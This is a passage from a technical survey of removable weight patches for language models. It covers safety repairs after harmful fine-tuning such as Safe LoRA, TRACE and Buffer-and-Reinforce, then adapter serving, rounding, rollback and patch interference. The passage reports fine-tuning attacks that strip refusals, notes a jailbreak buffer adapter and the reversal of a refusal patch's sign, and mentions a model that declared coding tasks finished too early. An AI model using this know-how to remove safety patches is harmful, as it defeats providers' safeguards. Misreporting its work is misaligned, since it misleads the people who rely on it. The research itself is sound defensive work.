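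In the main Safe LoRA experiment, Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 95.8% after training on 100 harmful examples. Applying Safe LoRA to every adapted layer lowered the rate to 3.0% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.54 to 6.34. The original model had an attack success rate of 3.0% and an MT-Bench score of 6.31, so removing the adapter would have worked equally well.

A more informative test mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 conversations to summarize. Safe LoRA changed about 11% of the layers, and attack success fell from 45.5% to 8.8%. Fine-tuning had raised the summarization score from 34% to 50.7%, and Safe LoRA lowered it only to 49.8%. Here the method did at least partly separate the summarization skill from the harmful behavior. On Llama-3-8B, Safe LoRA had to change about 35% of the layers.

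### Correcting weights and activations together

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, combine negation with activation steering. They train a copy of the aligned model on harmful answers, compute its task vector τ_H, keep only the 10% of entries with the largest magnitudes, and subtract the result from the customer's model:

θ_repaired = θ_ft − λτ′_H

The repair is only partly a weight patch, because it also steers activations in every layer. The steering direction comes from about 30 harmful questions, each paired once with a safe answer and once with a harmful one. The method then rescales the steered activations to their original length.

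Hazra and colleagues tested the method on three models fine-tuned for math or code, including the publicly released WizardMath. On WizardMath, the attack success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 79.6% to 51.4% with the weight change alone and to 37.7% with both the weight change and steering. Steering alone left it at 79.6%, so steering apparently helped only after the weight change had made safe answers more likely. The math score dropped by one point.

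The harmful answers used for τ_H came from one of the five test sets, but the repair also worked on the other four. One exception was the code model EvolCodeAlpaca on HEx-PHI, where attack success fell only from 81.2% to 65.8%. The evaluation also measured over-refusal, which most research in this area does not, and WizardMath's over-refusal rate fell from 6.1% to 2.6%.

### Why a stronger repair costs more of the task

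Bhardwaj and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a useful change combined with a loss of safety:

θ_ft = θ_aligned + Δ_task − cδ

The number c is the amount of safety lost. Adding the patch gives

θ_repaired = θ_aligned + Δ_task + (λ − c)δ

The repair is exact only if λ equals c, and c differs between customers. With λ = 0.5, a customer whose training removed little safety, say c = 0.2, gets an excess of 0.3δ, while a customer with c = 2 is still missing 1.5δ. The provider can't determine c from the weights, so it has to test each model or accept a compromise value of λ.

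Adding too much δ can harm performance on the customer's task. Besides safety, δ contains style and general ability, as the toxicity vector does, so it overlaps with the directions that the task uses. Even without this overlap, a large enough patch moves the weights into a region where performance deteriorates.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measured how restoring safety affects task performance by applying RESTA at increasing strengths (λ) to two customers' models, one trained on harmful examples and the other on summaries. From the weakest to the strongest setting, the first model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the second model's summarization score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%, and no single λ suited both.

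Safe LoRA has a milder version of the same tradeoff between safety and task accuracy. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) varied the threshold that determines how many layers Safe LoRA changes. From the loosest to the strictest setting, harmful answers fell from 29.9% to 21.6%, and math accuracy fell from 73.0% to 69.3%.

### TRACE: training one patch against many damaged models

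Li and colleagues leave the merging formula alone and train a better patch. Their setting is a provider that fine-tunes all the weights on a customer's data, then offers the result only through an online interface. The provider trains the patch φ, a LoRA adapter of rank 64, before any customer arrives, by alternating between two steps:

1. Damage the model a little. With the patch switched off, update the model's weights on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of harmless tasks.
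2. Repair the damage. Freeze those weights, switch the patch on, and train only the patch, on refusals of harmful requests and on harmless tasks.

In symbols, with L for the training error and η for the step sizes:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η₁∇L(θ_{t−1}; harmful answers, tasks)

φ_t = φ_{t−1} − η₂∇L(θ_t + φ_{t−1}; refusals, tasks)

The model gets steadily worse during this process, and the patch has to work at each stage. Afterward, the provider discards the damaged model and adds φ to every customer's checkpoint at full strength (θ_ft + φ). Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, and adding it takes 0.4 seconds per customer.

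The provider's examples came from the datasets BeaverTails and WizardLM, and the simulated customers used other datasets. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that the Llama Guard 3 classifier labeled safe. The first three columns of results are for customers who trained only on harmful examples, and the last two are for a customer who mixed harmful examples with summaries. SafeDelta is another projection method, and OneShot briefly retrains each customer's model on safety data.

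| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 500 | 1,000 | Mixed data | Summarization score, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 47% |
| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% | 13% | 48% |
| Safe LoRA | 18% | 8% | 23% | 83% | 8% |
| SafeDelta | 18% | 12% | 15% | 98% | 37% |
| OneShot | 100% | 67% | 13% | 47% | 47% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% |

RESTA's results fit the explanation in terms of c. Its fixed strength was enough for the customer with 100 examples but far too weak for the other two customers, although the three datasets differ in content as well as size. Safe LoRA and SafeDelta blocked most harm in the mixed setting but damaged the summaries.

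Li and colleagues highlight a gain of up to 77 points over the best alternative. That gain comes from the test with 1,000 examples, where TRACE reached 100% and Safe LoRA 23%. With 100 examples, TRACE only tied with OneShot. On Qwen3.5-9B, TRACE was slightly less safe than SafeDelta in two of three mixed settings, where its lower score was 94%, but it did less damage to task performance there. Across all twelve combinations of model and task, TRACE changed task scores by at most 1.7 points. When the customers trained for 30 passes through their data instead of five, at least 98.7% of answers were still safe.

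The improvement looks smaller with a different judge. When GPT-5.6 Luna counted refusals, the unrepaired model refused 58% of harmful requests after training on the 500 examples and 43% after training on the 1,000. TRACE raised these rates to 96% and 94%. In the same settings, the guard classifiers had rated at most 11% of the unrepaired models' answers safe. The repair clearly works, but the unrepaired models may have been much safer than the table suggests.

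Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the training matter:

| Patch training | Safe answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.6% | 68.3 |
| On the undamaged model only | 16.0% | 65.9 |
| On the final damaged model only | 9.0% | 66.4 |
| Without harmless tasks in step 2 | 5.1% | 24.7 |
| Full TRACE | 100% | 68.0 |

The second row suggests that ordinary safety adapters, such as those of Mou and colleagues, which learn from a single undamaged model, may not transfer to versions that customers have fine-tuned. Without harmless tasks in step 2, the patched model just repeated certain tokens, and the classifier labeled nearly all of this output unsafe.

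Replacing RESTA's safety vector with the patch φ raised the share of safe answers from 74.4% to 97.8% and the summarization score from 6.3% to 46.3%. This supports the claim that the main problem is the patch's content rather than the formula for adding it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their patch for over-refusal, a test also missing for Mou and colleagues' adapters. The omission matters because the patch learned a single stock refusal. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the method works on much larger models, and what happens if a customer submits many training jobs to find one that defeats the patch.

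### Buffer-and-Reinforce: a temporary adapter during training

Ham and colleagues try to keep harmful behavior out of the customer's fine-tuning update. Their method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, deliberately makes the model behave harmfully during the customer's training.

This works because training pushes harder on tokens that the model finds unlikely. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If an aligned model gives the next token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. A model that already complies might give it 0.9, so the push is only 0.1. Harmful examples then change the customer's adapter very little, while examples of the customer's real task can still change it substantially.

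The provider prepares two adapters in advance, then uses them as follows:

1. Train a buffer adapter on 5,000 harmful questions with compliant answers.
2. With the buffer attached and frozen, train a safety adapter to restore refusals, using harmless questions as well so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.
3. For each customer, attach the buffer and train a separate user adapter on the customer's data.
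4. Remove the buffer, and merge the user adapter with the safety adapter.

The merge reduces the overlap between the two remaining adapters. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the output directions of the user adapter W_U, and W_S is the safety adapter, then

W_final = W_aligned + ½[W_U + (I − αQQᵀ)W_S]

The formula removes everything in W_S that writes along the user adapter's directions when α = 1, and nothing when α = 0. Ham and colleagues chose 0.1. The factor ½ also halves the customer's change, much as Farn and colleagues did by interpolation.

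In the main experiment, a customer fine-tunes Llama-3-8B on 900 math word problems and 100 harmful examples. A classifier measures the share of harmful answers.

| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.2% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| Buffer only | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Safety adapter only | 9.6% | 67.3% |
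| Both, α = 0 | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| Both, α = 0.1 | 8.4% | 77.5% |

An appendix gives 18.0% and 63.3% for Safe LoRA, which makes the new method's lead in accuracy look larger. The comparison in the table is fairer, because the appendix run projected the customer's update onto the directions of the safety adapter, whereas Safe LoRA normally uses the difference between the chat and raw models.

The buffer alone kept the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning, and adding the safety adapter made it safer than the original. The last two rows show the trade-off again, since reducing the overlap raised accuracy by 3.5 points but nearly doubled the harmful answers. However, accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with α (it was 75.8% at 0.3, 77.2% at 0.5 and 76.2% at 1), so some of the gain at 0.1 may be noise.

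The method's safety hardly depended on how much of the customer's data was harmful. As the harmful share rose from zero to 100%, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 8.1% and 8.8%, while Safe LoRA's rose from 20.0% to 53.2%. The rate was higher when another language model rewrote the requests to get around refusals, at 27%, compared with 68.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because math word problems are a poor test of the trade-off. Six of the eight rival methods in Ham and colleagues' comparison also beat ordinary fine-tuning on these problems. Li and colleagues found the same in some cases, such as when SafeDelta raised Llama's math score from 55% to 71%. They suggest that fine-tuning damages some of the original model's mathematical ability and that merging partly restores it. Buffer-and-Reinforce scored 93.8% on classifying the sentiment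 of film reviews, where fine-tuning worked well, two points below ordinary fine-tuning.

Buffer-and-Reinforce can't repair an already fine-tuned model, since the buffer has to be present during training. The provider must also guard the buffer, because an attacker could use it as is to jailbreak the model. Ham and colleagues tested models with 4 to 13 billion weights and note that a model with stronger defenses might be harder to jailbreak, which would weaken the buffer's effect.

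### Tests on data the designers did not choose

Designers of a repair usually test it on models they damaged themselves, so they can tune the method to the kind of damage they expect. Tests by other teams are a better guide, although these teams often have a rival method to promote. Safe LoRA has had the most such tests. The rates can be compared only within a row.

| Test of Safe LoRA | Customer's data | Harmful answers, no repair | Harmful answers, repaired |
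|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues (designers) | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Ham and colleagues | Math, 10% harmful | 75.2% | 26.6% |
| Ham and colleagues | All harmful | 81.0% | 53.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 500 harmful examples | 90% | 92% |

The second row differs slightly from the earlier figure of 26.0% because it averages three runs. Li and colleagues' result may partly reflect a harder setting, since they fine-tuned all the weights, which Hsu and colleagues had tried only on Llama-2-7B. But results with harmless data vary too. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), after training on the Dolly instructions, Llama-2-7B with Safe LoRA gave no harmful answers, while Llama-3.1-8B gave them 11.0% of the time. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) found practically no benefit from Safe LoRA, with attack success at 53.7% with it and 54.1%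 without it.

RESTA did better on models that others had fine-tuned. In Han and Takahashi's comparison, its modest safety gain on eight public models was slightly larger than the average safety loss from fine-tuning. Hazra and colleagues also used public fine-tuned models, which makes their evidence for Safety Arithmetic somewhat stronger than if they had tested only models they fine-tuned themselves. None of these comparisons includes plain interpolation, which needs the least compute and would be a natural baseline.

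For TRACE and Buffer-and-Reinforce, the designers chose all the data, but both teams gave the provider and the customers different harmful datasets. TRACE's datasets are not fully independent, because the same research group created BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, the source of the 1,000 harmful examples. This can't explain TRACE's lead over RESTA in that test, because RESTA's vector also came from BeaverTails. When Ham and colleagues also trained their adapters on three other datasets, harmful answers rose from 8.4% to between 11.9% and 14.1%.

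A provider that controls the training could also mix safety examples into the customer's data. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, this lowered attack success to 2.0%, compared with 10.5% for the best repair after training, which was the paper's own method. Ham and colleagues found that mixing works only when little of the customer's data is harmful. With safety examples equal to 10% of the customer's data, the model gave harmful answers 7.9% of the time when none of that data was harmful, 19.6% when a tenth was, and 66.3% when half was. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) compared three other defenses that act during training, and none worked across all the attacks, fine-tuning methods and tasks it covered.

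## Attaching, merging and removing a patch

An operator can keep a patch in a separate file and run it alongside the original weights, or merge it into those weights and save the result as an ordinary model. Merging avoids the extra computation, but a separate adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so the operator can switch it off at any time or apply it only to some requests.

Full-size task vectors are practical only when merged into the weights, since multiplying every input by a second matrix as large as W would roughly double the computation. LoRA adapters and the rank-one patches computed from activations are small enough to merge or keep separate.

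### Switching an adapter on and off

PEFT, an open-source library from Hugging Face, implements the method of Hu and colleagues. A developer can load several adapters onto one model, choose the active one, and delete any of them. The library can merge an adapter in two ways. One keeps the adapter in memory so that the developer can "unmerge" it later. The other returns a standalone model and discards the adapter, which is convenient for deployment but risky if the developer then overwrites the only copy of the original model.

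Detaching an adapter restores the original model exactly only if the original weights are unchanged. Some LoRA variants in PEFT, such as OLoRA and LoRA-GA, alter those weights before training starts, so removing the adapter leaves the altered weights in place. The operator then has to reload the original file.

vLLM is a widely used program for serving a model to many users at once. Its documentation page *LoRA Adapters* explains that each adapter has a name, and a request selects an adapter by giving that name in place of the model's. The base model remains available under its own name, so the operator can easily test a patch by sending the same prompt to the patched and unpatched versions on the same server. However, users who can choose any name can avoid the patch, so the operator has to choose the name for them.

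vLLM currently allows only one adapter per prompt. An operator with two patches therefore has to combine them into one adapter first.

Operators can also load, replace and unload adapters while the server is running. vLLM's developers warn against using this feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, which documents similar features in Dynamo, advises operators to keep the loading interface on a trusted administrative network. Anyone who can load an adapter could undermine a model's safety by loading a refusal patch with its sign reversed.

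### Serving many adapters on one base

Servers usually process several users' requests together as a batch. With separate adapters, the server multiplies the whole batch by W, then adds to each request's result the output of that request's adapter. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes the systems that made this efficient. Punica introduced a GPU routine for batching requests that use different adapters, and CaraServe starts processing a request on the CPU while its adapter is still loading onto the GPU.

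*S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters from one machine. It keeps the adapters in the same pool of GPU memory as the intermediate results of ongoing conversations. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public demonstration that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from one GPU, loading each adapter from storage when a request needed it.

These systems exist mainly to serve different tasks and customers, but they would also suit behavior patches. An operator could apply a new patch to 1% of requests, compare the results with the unpatched model's, and extend or withdraw the patch without restarting the server. With merged patches, the same trial would require a second full copy of the model.

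### Rounding in a merged patch

Subtracting a merged patch does not always restore the original weights exactly, because computers round the results. Most language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. In this format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078 and the next below is about 0.9961.

Suppose a patch adds 0.003 to a weight of 1.0. The exact sum, 1.003, is closer to 1.0 than to 1.0078, so it rounds to 1.0 and the weight doesn't change. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961, so removing the patch leaves the weight below its original value.

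| Change to a weight of 1.0 | Weight after adding | Weight after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.9961 |
| 0.005 | 1.0078 | 1.0 |

When the patch adds 0.001, the weight doesn't change, so it still has its original value after the patch is subtracted. When the patch adds 0.005, the weight rises by 0.0078 instead, but subtracting the patch restores the original value.

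Subtraction fails to restore the weight in the middle row because the gaps between representable numbers are twice as wide just above 1 as just below it. Where the gaps are equal on both sides, the two roundings cancel and subtraction restores the weight, except in exact ties. The gap width changes only at powers of two, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so most weights should come back exactly, but a scattered minority won't. These errors can't be corrected from the merged model alone, because different original weights can merge to the same value. If the patch adds 0.003, for instance, original weights of 1.0 and 0.9961 both become 1.0.

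Rounding can also make merging patches one at a time give a different result from merging their sum. If two patches each add 0.003 to a weight of 1.25, merging them separately leaves the weight at 1.25, but merging their sum changes it to 1.2578.

*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, gives the general rule that bfloat16 loses every change smaller than 1/512 of the weight and, for some weights, changes of up to 1/256.

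### When merging loses the fix

Behavior patches can be that small. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) trained a LoRA adapter to correct Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, which sometimes repeated failed steps or declared a task finished too early during long coding tasks. The adapter's median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighboring bfloat16 numbers.

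Merging the adapter changed 2.6% of the weights it applied to. The change left after merging was about a third the size of the trained change and pointed in a rather different direction (cosine similarity 0.26).

Sandha and colleagues rounded the merged weights at every training step and measured the error on the rounded model. They chose this over making the adapter larger to avoid changing the rest of the model's behavior. Rounding still erased most of the adapter's change, but training could adjust the part that remained. For comparison, they trained a second adapter on the same data without rounding during training, then merged it.

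| Nemotron-3.5, 120 billion weights | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Original, NVIDIA's scores | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Original, tested by Sandha and colleagues | 63.3 | not tested |
| Ordinary adapter, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| Adapter trained with rounding, merged | 69.1 | 72.3 |

Both tests measure the share of programming tasks that the model completes. Once merged, the ordinary adapter gave essentially no improvement over the original, even though the merge kept the same share of its change. The merged model loaded and ran normally, with no error to show that the fix was missing. The researchers conclude that merging destroyed most of the ordinary adapter's benefit. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include that adapter's score before merging, so it doesn't show how much benefit there was to lose.

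A second example comes from *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, in which Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained adapters that make smaller models, with 2 and 8 billion weights, less easily swayed by hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Merging the adapters into bfloat16 weights changed the results of 48 of 51 checkpoints by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, though this count doesn't measure how large the changes were.

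Separate adapters can fail silently too. Sandha and colleagues found that an adapter for a smaller Nemotron model acted at only 40–50% of its strength when the software rounded the original layer's output before adding the adapter's contribution. With an earlier adapter for the 120-billion-parameter model, vLLM skipped 80 of the 232 modules (parts of the network) that the adapter was supposed to change, without reporting an error. However operators attach a patch, they have to test for the original fault on the model exactly as users will receive it.

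### Merging into quantized weights

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, which makes the gaps between the values a weight can take much wider. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format, each weight is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, multiplied by a scale that 16 weights share. If the scale is 0.01, the nearest values to a weight of 0.04 are 0.03 and 0.06. As long as the scale stays the same, a patch has to add more than 0.01 or subtract more than 0.005 to change the weight.

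Merging a patch by converting the weights back to a finer format, adding the patch, and quantizing again can erase much of the patch's effect. The original weights already lie exactly on the 4-bit grid, so quantizing usually rounds a slightly changed weight back to its original value. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Merging this way lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 49.2% of the model without the adapter. On the same task, however, gpt-oss-120B, which uses a different 4-bit format, lost only 0.8 points.

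Removal is also harder, because quantizing again can round different original weights to the same stored value. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the original can't be reconstructed from the merged file, even when the adapter was trained to survive quantization. The operator therefore needs a saved copy of the original checkpoint.

One solution is to keep the adapter separate instead of merging it. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a system that runs models with 35 billion weights from an ordinary solid-state drive. The system keeps a 42-megabyte adapter separate from a read-only 4-bit base without measurably slowing text generation. Merging would have preserved only 18% of the adapter's effect on the model's output scores.

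Another solution is to train an adapter that changes only the part of the number format it can be merged into. *QA-LoRA* (2023) does this for integer formats that have a zero-point, an adjustable offset shared by a group of weights. Merging changes the offsets but not the integers. NVFP4 has no zero-points, so Li, Wang and colleagues trained changes to the shared scales instead and rounded them during training. Subtracting the scale changes restored the original 4-bit Llama model byte for byte.

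The subtraction worked only with the rounded changes that the merge had applied. Subtracting the unrounded changes learned in training left 0.61% of the scale bytes wrong. Storing the rounded changes takes 1.7 gigabytes, compared with about 6 for the whole checkpoint, so the main advantage over keeping the original is disk space. These adapters taught ordinary tasks, but removing a behavior patch would use the same arithmetic.

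### Training on top of a patch

Rounding errors are small compared with what happens when someone trains a patched model further. Let θ₀ be the original weights, τ the patch, and Δ(θ) the change that later training makes when it starts from weights θ. The model after training is

θ₀ + τ + Δ(θ₀ + τ)

Subtracting τ after further training leaves θ₀ + Δ(θ₀ + τ), where Δ(θ) is the change that training makes to weights starting at θ. Without the patch, the same training would have produced θ₀ + Δ(θ₀). The two results generally differ because each training step depends on the current weights.

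For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 1, and a patch raises it to 2. Further training then moves it to 3, the best value for a new task. This training added only 1 because the patch had already moved the weight partway, so subtracting the patch leaves the weight at 2. Without the patch, training would have moved the weight from 1 to 3, so the model is now worse at the new task than if it had never had the patch.

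If the patch is very small and the later training is brief, the difference may be negligible. Otherwise, the exact fix is to return to θ₀ and repeat the later training with the same data in the same order.

Keeping the patch in a separate file doesn't avoid this problem if the patch was active during later training. Ham and colleagues' Buffer-and-Reinforce method depends on this effect, because the customer's adapter remains different after the provider removes the buffer.

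### Records needed for a rollback

The most important thing to record is the exact version of the base model, preferably with a copy of its weights. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, app developers could train LoRA adapters for the language model on Apple's devices, but each adapter worked with only one version of that model. Developers who wanted to support several versions had to train a separate adapter of about 160 megabytes for each. In vLLM, a newer configuration format lets the operator record an adapter's base model, which the older format left unspecified.

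The record must also include the patch's strength, because the matrices alone don't determine it. Ordinary LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, but PEFT also supports a variant that uses α/√r. If α and r are both 16, the multiplier is 1 under the first rule and 4 under the second. Subtracting a merged patch with the wrong rule would leave a large change in the weights.

A list of the modified modules matters because the same file can have different effects on different servers. vLLM, for example, lets an operator restrict adapters to certain modules when starting the server.

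An operator who merges a patch should store the numerical change as well as the recipe for computing it, because some recipes depend on the weights and give a different change after the merge. One example is the amplification formula from the activation methods, ΔW = λv(vᵀW). If the first row of W is (2, 0), v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.5, the patch adds (1, 0) and the row becomes (3, 0). Recomputing the patch from the new weights gives (1.5, 0), and subtracting that leaves (1.5, 0) instead of (2, 0).

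The order in which patches are applied matters because each recipe may use weights that an earlier patch has changed. The record should therefore list the patches in order, along with the number format and any training done between patches.

### What removal cannot undo

Restoring the weights changes only what the model does afterward. If a faulty patch caused a model to give wrong medical advice for a week, users still have that advice, programs may have acted on it, and conversation logs still contain it.

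Other models may have learned from a patched model's answers. For instance, Arif and colleagues train their safety prefix on the outputs of a safer reference model. If the reference model had a bad patch when it produced those outputs, removing the patch later would not change the prefix. A provider can trace such effects only if it records which patched version produced each piece of training data.

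The provider of an open-weight model can't control whether users remove a patch. If the patch is a separate adapter, users can run the weights without it. Merging the patch into the weights makes removal less convenient, but it offers little protection if the unpatched weights are also public, because a user can download those instead or subtract them from the patched weights to get a copy of the patch.

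### Use in deployed products

No AI provider appears to have publicly documented fixing a fault in its own deployed model with a removable weight patch. OpenAI used prompt instructions and a full rollback in the two incidents described in the introduction. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that providers don't use such patches privately, because they rarely explain how an update changed the weights, and a merged adapter looks like any other update from the outside.

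The closest public example is the pair of corrected Nemotron models that Sandha and colleagues released as merged weights through their company, Abacus.AI. Everything except the adapted weights is byte-identical to NVIDIA's open-weight release, so anyone can check what changed or return to the original.

In a research proposal, Arif and colleagues describe a vendor that sends customers small safety patches between major releases. The patch is a prefix and does not change the model's weights.

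Apple supported adapters on consumer devices, mainly to teach its model specialized tasks. It also suggested them for cases where the model must follow a particular style, format or policy. Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum. A developer who had to retrain adapters for every new base model had asked there for a version compatible with OS 27.

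## Why two patches interfere

Two patches that each pass their tests can still cause unwanted behavior when an operator installs both, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, w₁ + w₂), which is the sum of its weights if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Large language models mostly use smoother versions of this function. Both weights start at −0.5. Patch A adds 0.8 to w₁, and patch B adds 0.8 to w₂.

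| Patches installed | w₁ + w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| A | −0.2 | 0 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Neither patch has any visible effect alone, but together they switch the unit on, even though they change different weights. Written as vectors, the patches are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), which are orthogonal (perpendicular).

Interference is the difference between what two patches do together and what their separate effects would predict. For any output f of a model with weights θ, it is

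I = f(θ + A + B) − f(θ + A) − f(θ + B) + f(θ)

In the example, I = 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6. It would be zero if the two effects were additive.

Two patches can also interfere on one input but not on another. In a real network each weight multiplies an input, so the unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The table shows the patches interfering when both inputs are 1. For the input (1, 0), patch A raises the output from 0 to 0.3, patch B has no effect, and the two together also give 0.3, so they don't interfere.

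### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what a model needs for task vectors to combine cleanly. They call the condition weight disentanglement. Each vector may change the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. For two vectors with strengths α₁ and α₂, this means

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for every input x from task 1

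The same holds for task 2 with the roles swapped, and on all other inputs the model behaves as if it had no patch. For example, a patch against flattery would not change medical answers, and a patch against false medical advice would change only medical answers.

Weight disentanglement is stricter than zero interference. If two safety patches each lower a model's coding score by 10 points and together lower it by 20, their effects add exactly, so the interference I is zero. Both patches still violate weight disentanglement because coding is neither patch's task.

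Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far a model falls short by counting how often, on inputs from each task, a model with both vectors gave a different prediction from a model with only that task's vector. In the image model CLIP, this disentanglement error was small near the original weights and grew when both strengths exceeded 1. This may be because larger changes push more units across their thresholds, as with the two-weight unit.

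Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining, the initial training on broad data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a CLIP-sized network with random starting weights on eight tasks, and the copies averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks. Adding all eight task vectors to the untrained network raised its accuracy only from 5.3% to 5.5%. The same procedure on the pretrained network gave 71.4%.

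Some patches may avoid interfering because pretraining gives different tasks different internal features to use. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified linear model, the vectors for two tasks don't interfere if the tasks rely on entirely separate features. They acknowledge that real tasks often share features. Behavior patches may be especially likely to do so. In the training-free experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, applying only the patch against hallucination nearly halved the sycophancy score.

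### Training in a linearized model

The interference in the two-weight example comes from the bend in max(0, ·). A model without such bends would have no interference, and it is possible to build one by replacing the network with its tangent at the original weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·g(x)

The gradient g(x) lists how fast the output for x changes as each weight changes. In this linearized model, two task vectors applied separately change the output by τ₁·g(x) and τ₂·g(x), and applying both changes it by exactly the sum.

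Side effects are still possible. Liu and colleagues show that disentanglement in the linearized model requires only that τ₂·g(x) = 0 for every input x from task 1, and likewise with the tasks swapped. The linear formula doesn't guarantee this. But when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the disentanglement error of linearized CLIP models, it stayed low over a wider range of strengths than in the ordinary models.

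Fine-tuning the linearized model directly gave better task vectors. With all eight vectors added, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.5% in the smallest CLIP version and from 85.1% to 88.5% in the largest. Negation also improved. In the largest version, subtracting one of these vectors lowered accuracy on the target task to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for an ordinary vector. ImageNet accuracy was 72.5% in both cases.

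The two-weight unit also shows a drawback of linearization. At a sum of −1 the slope of max(0, ·) is zero, so the linearized unit outputs 0 whatever the patches add. This prevents interference, but it also prevents any patch from switching the unit on. CLIP had a milder version of this problem. Putting ordinary task vectors into the linearized form of the smallest model gave an average accuracy of only 57.1% on the eight tasks. Training in the linearized form more than made up the loss, producing the 76.5% reported above.

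The patched model also has to run in linearized form, which takes more compute. The result isn't an ordinary checkpoint, so an operator couldn't simply load it into standard serving software. These experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show whether linearized training would make safety patches for a chatbot easier to combine.

### The interaction ratio

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured interference in language models directly. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B for math, code, following general instructions, and safety. They used 3,000 examples to train each adapter and repeated the training with three random seeds. They rescaled all the adapters to the same size so that differences in size couldn't explain the results.

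For each pair, they added the two adapters at strengths α and β, each taking the seven values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2. This gives a 7 × 7 grid of models, of which 36 contain both patches. For each model they recorded the logits for the first token of its response. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The prediction for two patches that don't interact is

ℓ_add = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0)

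where ℓ(α, β) stands for the logits at those strengths. This is the four-term formula again, rearranged.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", patch A alone makes "Yes" twice as likely as "No", and patch B alone makes it three times as likely. Adding logits multiplies odds, so the prediction for both patches is six to one, or about 86% "Yes". If the model with both patches begins its answer with "Yes" only 60% of the time, the difference between 86% and 60% is interference. The prediction uses the actual single-patch models at each strength, so a patch isn't counted as interfering just because doubling its strength doesn't double its effect.

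To compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The interaction ratio is

R = mean JSD(both patches, prediction) / mean JSD(both patches, original model)

The averages cover 60 prompts and the 36 grid points. R measures the departure from additivity relative to how far the patches moved the model. Combining a code adapter with a random change of the same size gave an R of 0.1–0.5%. Two code adapters that differed only in their random seed gave 9.3% on code prompts, although the team had expected a value near the bottom of the scale. Adding two such adapters is much like doubling one, so part of the 9.3% comes from the curvature of a single patch.

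| Prompts | R, code + math | R, code + safety | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| Math | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |

The code adapter interfered much more with the safety adapter than with the math adapter, but only on some prompts. On safety prompts the difference was uncertain (the 95% interval just includes zero), and on math prompts there was almost no difference.

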